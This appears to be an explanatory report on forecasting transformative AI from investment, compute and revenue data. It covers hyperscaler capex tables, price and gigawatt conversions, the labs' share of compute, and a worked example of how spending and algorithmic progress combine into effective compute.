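# Forecasting transformative AI from investment, computing power and revenue

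## Two ways to forecast transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters use two kinds of evidence to estimate when it will arrive. Research-based forecasts draw on the problems researchers have yet to solve, expert judgement, AI systems' test scores, and the pace of research. Investment-based forecasts draw on how much companies spend on AI, how much computing capacity that spending buys, what customers pay for the products, and the market value of the companies involved.

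Much of the spending is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. The largest spenders are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres. They are buying compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation available to develop and run AI. Their customers include frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models. Analysts usually describe a lab's income by its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. A lab that takes in $1 billion in June has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earns in later months.

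Forecasters disagree about whether to give more weight to investment or to unsolved research problems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe the investment of the big technology firms as "an implicit forecast". On that view, a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres tells us more about the future than a researcher who lists unsolved problems. The opposing view is that the spending shows only what managers and investors believe, while the date of transformative AI depends on whether researchers solve those problems.

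### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined transformative AI for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests. An AI system would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that itself drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human employees, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could also qualify if they were powerful enough to drive the transition. The definition is looser than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which require human-level ability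 across a wide range of work, because a system could transform the economy through a few domains and remain poor at the rest.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI pictured a much smaller change than it describes, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. An AI industry could outgrow smartphones or online advertising and still cause far less change than the Industrial Revolution did.

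Such a large change is hard to date, so many forecasters choose a narrower threshold, and their choice determines which indicators are relevant. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this as an AI capable enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could exist inside one company before it affected anything else, so tests of coding ability are the most direct evidence of progress towards it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes at a set success rate, commonly 50%. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests a possible commercial indicator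 as well, which is when AI coding revenue looks set to exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

Revenue matters more directly if the threshold is the automation of all remote work. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, observes that no benchmark measures that ability, so he uses revenue instead. He sets the threshold at about $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays people for jobs they could do from home. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Extrapolating labour's share of the US economy instead would put full automation a century or more away.

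A third possible threshold is explosive economic growth, which can be tracked through national statistics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 of these for the United States and compares each with the range expected from its own history. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing long upward trends. Growth in output and productivity was ordinary, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. Because the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, the tracker is better at confirming a transformation than at giving early warning of one.

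Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing these thresholds. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when measurable social change begins. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### The investment loop

Investment-based forecasts rest on a causal loop. Companies invest in AI because they expect to profit from it. The investment buys compute, and more compute, together with better methods, produces more capable models. Those models earn revenue, which pays for further investment and raises the profit companies expect from it. If the strength of each link stayed constant, a forecaster could work out the arrival date from the budgets, but every link can weaken.

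Investment can grow without a well-founded expectation of profit. Sarma and colleagues note that a firm may spend because falling behind a rival that reached transformative AI first would be catastrophic, even if its managers doubt that anyone will get there soon. A few hyperscalers also hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive ways to invest it. Investment can also grow ahead of revenue. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a response to *AI 2027*, highlights the scenario's projection of $500 billion a year in data-centre investment against $26 billion in revenue. The post says investors might keep funding such a buildout in pursuit of a speculative payoff, but expresses doubt that Wall Street expects one.

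How much compute an investment buys depends on prices and supply. According to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. When prices rise, growth in spending overstates growth in compute, because part of the extra money goes to higher chip prices.

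It is even harder to establish how much capability a given amount of compute yields, partly because methods improve at the same time and partly because little data is public. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled data on 62 AI systems, only seven of which had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Plotting one against the other for those seven does not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

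Revenue does not rise at a fixed rate as models improve, either. Erdil calculated in April 2025 that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity based on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. That figure had hardly changed since the launch of ChatGPT, although models had improved dramatically. Revenue had grown because more chips were serving customers. Better models presumably helped to attract those customers, but anyone using revenue to measure capability would largely have been measuring the number of chips in use.

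Finally, revenue has to fund further investment. Todd calls this the flywheel, in which more revenue means more money for compute. But a lab whose costs exceed its revenue still depends on outside investors, who can stop funding it.

Research-based forecasts also depend on the loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models research progress but takes compute growth as an input. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with growth then slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Someone has to pay for that compute, so a collapse in investment would upset this forecast as well as those that start from financial data.

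### The case for commercial signals

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A lab can tune a model to do well on a known test, but a customer who keeps paying is probably getting something useful. He acknowledges that price and value can differ, but expects price to be below value because competition from freely downloadable models holds it down. If so, revenue understates how useful AI has become. The argument is stronger for customers who renew after a trial than for those who are still experimenting.

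Budgets differ from survey answers because managers who build data centres for demand that never comes lose a great deal of money, while an expert who gives a survey a wrong date loses nothing. Sarma and colleagues call this "skin in the game" and contrast it with the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. The most ambitious single project of that period, the Cyc knowledge base, received about $500 million over a decade. The big technology firms now spend more than a hundred times that amount on AI infrastructure every year. This is good evidence that the managers believe their own forecasts, but they can still be wrong.

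A company has to settle the site, power supply and chip orders well before a data centre opens, so its current capex commitments are also a fairly firm guide to the compute available in the next few years. Forecasters have no similar guide to research discoveries, because laboratories cannot schedule them.

The weaknesses of surveys and test scores also strengthen the commercial case. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar. Test scores have different problems. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative observations came from METR's time-horizon programme, so an error in that programme would affect most of the record. METR has also revised its test suite, and Costa's fit to the seven systems with scores on both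 versions implies that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. With only seven systems that figure is rough, but a forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake a change in the test for a change in AI.

### The case for research signals

Investment depends on beliefs about AI, and those beliefs may all come from the same people. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms that invest the most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts. If a lab's leaders persuade investors that transformative AI is two years away, the resulting data centres are not separate evidence for that date, because the investment was based on the leaders' forecast.

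AI products can also sell well without being transformative. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* reported that expected dates for AGI had slipped into the 2030s, but it predicted no delay in adoption and said start-ups were growing faster than ever. Later forecasts have superseded the claim about dates, but adoption can still grow while AGI is delayed. Systems only somewhat better than today's might earn trillions of dollars if businesses had a decade to build products around them. A given level of revenue is therefore stronger evidence of transformative AI if the industry reaches it in two years than if it takes ten.

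Transformative AI could also come from a breakthrough that needs little capital. When Karnofsky wrote in 2016, there was little investment to extrapolate from. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. He still put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His case relied on conversations with a few researchers who were listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions. He thought one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough, though he conceded that the whole exercise might be futile.

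Erdil disputes that such advances can be made on a small budget. He thinks most of the important software innovations took large amounts of compute to discover and work only at large scale. The value of capex as a signal depends largely on whether he is right. If he is, a breakthrough with little money is unlikely, and spending limits how fast research can go.

Research evidence can also change a forecast before customers notice anything. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of its arrival before 2029. Their largest single reason was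 METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), a speedup that sales figures could not have shown directly.

### Revenue or time horizon?

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose between the two signals. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) extends METR's time horizon. Its developers also considered extending AI revenue until it made up most of the world economy, which pointed to the early 2030s. They gave this method some weight but did not base the model on it. They argued that revenue trends change all the time, and they wanted to model what drives the changes. It was also unclear what level of revenue would amount to AGI.

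Revenue is arguably harder to game than a test, and its scale has a natural end point in the size of the world economy, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would suffice for transformative AI. But the end point is of limited help, because transformative AI would presumably arrive well before one industry's sales matched world output, and how long before can be very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster can say only that the leading lab will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when transformative AI arrives. If the lab's revenue grows tenfold a year, that range covers two years; if it grows threefold, the range covers more than four.

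The assumption of steady growth is even weaker. Fast-growing companies normally slow down as they get larger, and none has ever grown until it absorbed the world economy, so a forecaster who relied on precedent alone would conclude that AI will not either. Those who defend forecasting from revenue reply that AI, unlike earlier products, could in principle do any job. On this argument, forecasters should watch how long the growth lasts. Most companies slow down after one successful product, so a lab that was still more than doubling its annual sales at $100 billion would probably be repeatedly producing new and more useful systems.

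The two positions are closer than they look. Todd favours revenue, but would choose METR's time horizon if he could follow only one conventional benchmark. The AI Futures Project formally added revenue to its model in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* ties revenue to capability rather than to the date. The leading lab's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. A slowdown in data-centre construction therefore slows the revenue forecast too. The update also added a third measure, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers), and gave it the most weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took some confidence from the agreement. The agreement justifies only a little confidence, because he had supplied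 the estimates behind all three.

To make an investment-based forecast, a forecaster sets the threshold for transformative AI, measures the spending and the compute it buys, and estimates how much AI progress that compute produces. The forecaster then extrapolates revenue and uses company budgets and market prices to infer how much growth companies and investors expect. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the telecom boom of the 1990s help show how far builders can overshoot demand. Finally, the forecaster allows for the delay between investment and economic change, judges whether the spending can continue, compares the past accuracy of both kinds of forecast, and combines the result with the research evidence.

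## Measuring AI investment and the computing power it buys

Forecasters usually build an AI investment series from the accounts of a few large technology companies, which do most of the spending and must publish what they pay for property and equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) builds such a series for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as the first step in a model of economic growth. Wachter and Wachter took the figures up to 2025 from annual reports and most of those for 2026 from the companies' own forecasts. Microsoft puts no annual forecast in its filings, so they relied on analysts for its figure. No company had issued a forecast for 2027, so they estimated that year themselves.

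| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2027 figures deserve the least weight. Wachter and Wachter built them from signed contracts, leases and company statements about demand. Amazon's $285 billion, for example, rests partly on commitments by OpenAI to use about 2 gigawatts (GW) of Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use up to 5 GW. (Data centres are measured by the electrical power they can draw, and 1 GW would supply around a million American homes.) The Amazon figure therefore depends in part on the labs' plans for their own growth. Oracle's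 $105 billion is hard to reproduce. Wachter and Wachter describe it as an average across two financial years, but their estimates for those years, about $68 billion and $85–95 billion, average roughly $79 billion.

### More recent totals

Most of the companies have raised their 2026 forecasts since Wachter and Wachter collected them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the October guidance and got $720–740 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $135–145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and need to spend about the same in the fourth to meet their forecasts. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle brings the five-company total for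 2026 to about $795 billion.

The market research firm TrendForce has a higher total, partly because it also counts ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, for nine companies in all. Its October forecast was $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The four extra companies presumably account for most of the additional $160 billion in 2026, although TrendForce may also treat leases or financial years differently. TrendForce expects 60% growth in 2027, compared with the 44% implied by Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

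Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a broader measure. The bank's economists started from analysts' consensus forecast of $794 billion for the US hyperscalers and subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom. They then added AI-related spending by private companies, other listed US companies and companies abroad. They estimated a total of about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Two cross-checks, one using the profits of companies that supply the buildout and the other using government and trade data, gave similar totals. TrendForce's similar figure of $957 billion is weaker support, because it covers all the capex of nine companies, while Goldman Sachs tries to count only AI spending by a much larger group.

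### Choices that change the series

The hardest choice is how much of the capex to attribute to AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. Fitzgerald assigns $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter to its cloud division, and not all of that division's work is AI.

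Goldman Sachs treats everything above the 2022 level as AI spending because its equity analysts believe that nearly all the increase has gone to AI. Wachter and Wachter use the whole 2022 total as their measure of AI investment before the boom. The choice affects growth rates far more than levels. In the five-company series, total capex grows 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2026. Subtracting the 2022 level of $155 billion from each year leaves AI spending that rises from $71 billion to $600 billion, or about 8.5-fold. Subtraction exaggerates early growth because it implies that the companies spent nothing on AI in 2022. By 2026 the baseline is only a fifth of the total, so recent growth is a safer basis for extrapolation than growth since the start of the boom.

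A less obvious problem is that Wachter and Wachter's figures for Microsoft and Oracle mix financial and calendar years. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. The 2025 figures cover the financial year that ended in 2025, but the 2026 figures cover roughly the calendar year, so neither includes about $70 billion that the two companies spent in the second half of 2025. Moving both companies to calendar years, using the quarterly figures and growth rates in the paper's appendix, raises the 2025 total from $381 billion to about $410 billion and lowers growth in 2026 from 98% to about 83%.

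Companies also differ in how they report leases. Under a finance lease, a company pays in instalments for an asset it will use for most of the asset's life, much as if it had borrowed to buy it. Meta includes the principal it repays on these leases in its capex, which raised its 2025 figure from $69.7 billion to $72.2 billion. The cash figures in Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts exclude these leases. Amazon's total also depends on whether the analyst deducts equipment sales and incentive payments, so some reports give $128 billion for 2025 and others $132 billion. These discrepancies are small compared with the growth in spending.

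The larger omissions occur when someone else pays for the equipment. Fitzgerald notes that Meta will fund only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or supply their own, and Oracle leaves this equipment out of its capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of the buildout, the computing equipment in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its reported capex implies.

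Correcting for such gaps risks counting the same data centre twice. If Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic rents it, Amazon reports the construction as capex and Anthropic reports the rent as a cost, so the two figures should not be added together. Spending by neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, is usually safe to add. A hyperscaler that rents from CoreWeave normally records the payment as an operating cost, so the chips appear only in CoreWeave's capex. If the hyperscaler instead records the rented equipment as a finance lease, the owner may have reported the same equipment, so Goldman Sachs excludes those leases where it can. By Wachter and Wachter's count, four neoclouds and Elon Musk's xAI spent about $41 billion in 2025, or 11% of the five-company total.

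Commitments are much larger than spending and need a separate column. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, up from $332 billion six months earlier. It had a further $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur only about half of that by the end of 2030. The two companies' commitments probably overlap, because Anthropic rents capacity from Google and Google has to buy equipment to provide it. Commitments help to show how long companies plan to keep building, but the total gives little information about spending in any one year.

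The last choice is how to compare investment with the size of the economy. Wachter and Wachter put capex at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2022, but they divide the companies' worldwide spending by US output alone. Goldman Sachs counts only investment located in the United States and gets 1.8%. Neither percentage measures how much AI investment adds to GDP, because national accounts subtract imports. The asset manager PIMCO found in 2025 that US imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings had risen by about $16 billion.

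### Correcting for prices

A forecaster also has to adjust spending figures for price rises. If spending rises by 60% and prices by 30%, companies get only 23% more equipment (1.60 / 1.30 = 1.23).

The correction matters for 2027. When TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%, it cited more expensive server systems, component shortages and the advance payments that some suppliers now ask for. Memory was especially scarce. Some of the extra spending will therefore buy no extra equipment, and some of the advance payments may cover equipment that arrives after 2027. Meta similarly raised its 2026 forecast by $10 billion in April and gave higher component prices as a main reason.

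TrendForce also expects AI server revenue to grow by more than 90%, from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow by almost 36%. Revenue per server would then rise by about 41%. Part of that increase reflects the greater computing power of newer servers. In a June study described by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein compared Nvidia's new Vera Rubin server racks with the previous generation, Blackwell. A Vera Rubin rack can do 3.5 times as many calculations a second as a Blackwell rack. It also costs far more, but Bernstein calculated that each dollar spent on a complete data centre would still buy about 80% more computing power.

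Forecasters need different price indexes to estimate how many servers AI spending buys and how much computing power it buys. Dividing spending by the price of a server gives the number of servers, which helps in judging whether factories can make enough of them. Estimating computing power requires dividing by the price per unit of computing power, which can fall even as servers become more expensive.

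Both indices are volatile. The price of flash memory, used for storage, rose roughly elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026. Between June and October, Bernstein cut its estimate for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, partly because it lowered the assumed price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, by 36%. It also assumed less storage in each rack and left out external storage, so some of the fall reflects a change in what it counted.

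### Converting dollars into gigawatts

Power is a convenient unit for computing capacity because companies often announce data centres in gigawatts. The conversion from dollars depends heavily on the estimated cost per gigawatt. An investment of $1 trillion buys 80 GW at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, but 25 GW at $40 billion.

Most of the difference is the price of the computers. The lower figure is the midpoint of the $10–15 billion range that Wachter and Wachter use for building a data-centre campus. They do not itemise the figure, but it closely matches Bernstein's October estimate for a data centre without its server racks. *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), an account of the Bernstein study by the Chinese news agency 财联社, lists $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for power equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical work, a total of $12.7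 billion. Adding racks of chips, memory and networking brings the total to $34.6–39.5 billion, depending on the chip.

The range is narrow considering how much the racks differ. One of Google's systems costs less than 40% as much as an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack, but it also draws much less power, so a 1 GW site needs about 9,800 of Google's systems or 3,600 of Nvidia's. The two sites cost almost the same but provide different amounts of compute, so estimating compute from a total in gigawatts still requires adjusting for the chips used.

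The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt measures server power or the whole facility's power. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI data centres using satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity. Bernstein's estimates also refer to the whole facility.

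| Cost estimate | Cost per GW | What it covers | GW for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | $10–15 billion | Campus, apparently without servers | 67–100 |
| Bernstein, reported by 财联社 | $34.6–39.5 billion | Everything, per GW of facility power | 25–29 |
| Epoch AI, facility power | About $30 billion | Everything, per GW of facility power | 33 |
| Epoch AI, server power | $44 billion | Everything, per GW of server power | 23 |

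A forecast of usable compute should use the full cost per gigawatt, including chips, since a building without chips cannot train a model. It should apply that cost only to AI investment. Goldman Sachs puts US AI investment at $581 billion, which would buy about 16 GW at $37 billion per gigawatt. That is reasonably close to the 18 GW of new US capacity that Bernstein expects in 2026.

The worldwide figures agree less well. At the same price, Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion would buy 27 GW, but Bernstein expects manufacturers to ship enough AI equipment in 2026 to fill 35.5 GW of data centres. At Bernstein's own prices, that equipment would cost around $800–950 billion, nearly twice TrendForce's estimate of AI server revenue. Different definitions of an AI server may explain part of the gap. These discrepancies leave worldwide capacity additions uncertain by tens of percent, even for the current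 year.

### Who uses the capacity

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world total. The compute that the five labs didn't use went to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and ads for social media users.

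The estimate of how many AI chips are running depends on how quickly buyers install them. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI. These total 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips running worldwide if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies use the same chips for cloud customers and advertising.

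The leading labs' share of the world's AI compute has been rising. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. Estimates based on total capex would therefore have been too low for the growth of the leading labs' compute.

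Lab spending is a more direct measure. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, and its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Prices complicate these figures too. Anthropic's third-quarter total included $5 billion of short-term commitments, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), and short-term capacity cost much more than it would have under a multi-year contract.

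Labs mostly rent computing power, so their spending needs a different conversion into gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates, using a cost model, that owning and running 1 GW of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, or $13 billion if servers last only three years. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, Anthropic's current spending of about $40 billion a year would cover 4.7 GW, but cloud companies presumably charge more than their costs. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily that year, it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate Anthropic's spending would rent about 3 GW.

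OpenAI and Anthropic cannot outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled what they use each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. From then on, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, even allowing for better chips. A forecast that extends the two labs' recent compute growth past about 2030 therefore assumes that total investment will accelerate greatly.

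## Estimating how much AI progress the spending produces

Forecasters convert spending into AI progress through effective compute, which is the compute a lab uses multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the compute, the lab's chips become twice as useful and its effective compute doubles. The yearly growth is the product of three factors:

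*growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × algorithmic progress*

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability. If this factor is two per year, a lab can match last year's model with half the compute.

Spending here means the cost of the compute a lab uses during the year, whether it rents or owns the chips. Capex differs because the chips it buys keep working in later years. If capex has tripled every year and then stops growing, the number of chips in use still rises by about two-thirds in the next year, ignoring retirements. A freeze in capex therefore slows the growth of compute less at first than a freeze in spending on compute does.

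### From brain comparisons to measured trends

Compute-based forecasters estimate how much compute an advanced AI would need and then the year when someone could afford it. Early forecasts based the amount of compute on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

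Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train an AI comparable to the brain. It also projected algorithmic progress, and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which chips and methods improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks, so that AI can take over the remaining tasks sooner. With the settings he chose at the time, his model gave a date of 2040.

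Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. Updating only those growth rates with newer data moves his model's forecast around a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Forecasters can measure growth rates, but they have no good way to check the compute target, and estimates of it based on the brain or on evolution vary enormously. For that reason, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, uses compute growth to predict scores on existing tests and gives no date for human-level AI.

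### A worked example

Suppose each year spending triples, compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold. Effective compute then grows about 24-fold a year (3 × 1.35 × 6 = 24.3).

Forecasters compare the three contributions by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. On this scale, spending contributes 1.10 (34% of the growth), cheaper compute 0.30 (9%) and algorithms 1.79 (56%), for a total of 3.19. A logarithmic scale suits this comparison because test scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time compute multiplies by the same factor. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI found recent gains of about 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute.

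If spending stops growing and nothing else changes, effective compute grows 8.1-fold a year. That leaves 66% of the original pace.

The assumed factors for spending and compute per dollar are close to the historical record. Together they imply that compute grows about fourfold a year, at the low end of the four- to fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for leading training runs since 2010. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs grow about 2.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.3-fold. Those two figures imply compute growth of only about 3.3-fold a year, so its published trends are not fully consistent.

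The sixfold figure for algorithms comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their first problem was that old and new models rarely take the same tests, because tests that challenged the old models are too easy for the new ones. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted them to one formula:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the models took overlapping sets of tests, the fit places every model on one scale, including models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

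The formula does not include compute, so Ho and colleagues could later compare capability with training compute without having assumed how the two are related. Its weakness is that it reduces each model's capability to a single number. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images, so a lab that specialises can look more or less efficient than it is.

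Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3.5-fold a year to rumours of tenfold inside the labs. Spending's share of progress in the example rises to 41% at the lower rate and falls to 30% at the higher one. The exact rate matters much less than whether algorithmic progress would continue at all without growing budgets.

### Would algorithms keep improving on a flat budget?

If Erdil is right that important methods take large amounts of compute to discover, a flat budget would also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Time horizons, compute and algorithms have all grown at steady rates, and in this model the growth of compute causes the growth of the other two. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. In the note's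 illustration, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029 if compute growth slows by a plausible amount.

Under this model, a spending freeze has a much larger effect in the worked example. Compute grows 1.35-fold a year instead of fourfold, which is 21% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, from sixfold a year to about 1.5-fold, so effective compute only doubles each year.

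Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough translation into time horizons. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that corresponded to a time horizon that doubled about every four months. If capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, the example gives these results:

| Scenario | Effective compute, per year | Share of original pace | Time horizon doubles every |
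|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps tripling | 24-fold | 100% | 4 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 8-fold | 66% | 6 months |
| Flat spending, half of algorithmic progress slows with compute | 4-fold | 44% | 9 months |
| Flat spending, all algorithmic progress slows with compute | 2-fold | 21% | 19 months |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect in the first year or two, because a lab with a flat budget keeps its chips and its backlog of untested ideas. The model also rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. The historical data cannot test that assumption, because compute grew throughout the period and nobody has seen how algorithms progress when it stops growing.

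Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress may include some of the effect of growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new method improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a lab discovers the method early and measures the gain after years of growth in compute, the gain counts as algorithmic progress although it depended on scale.

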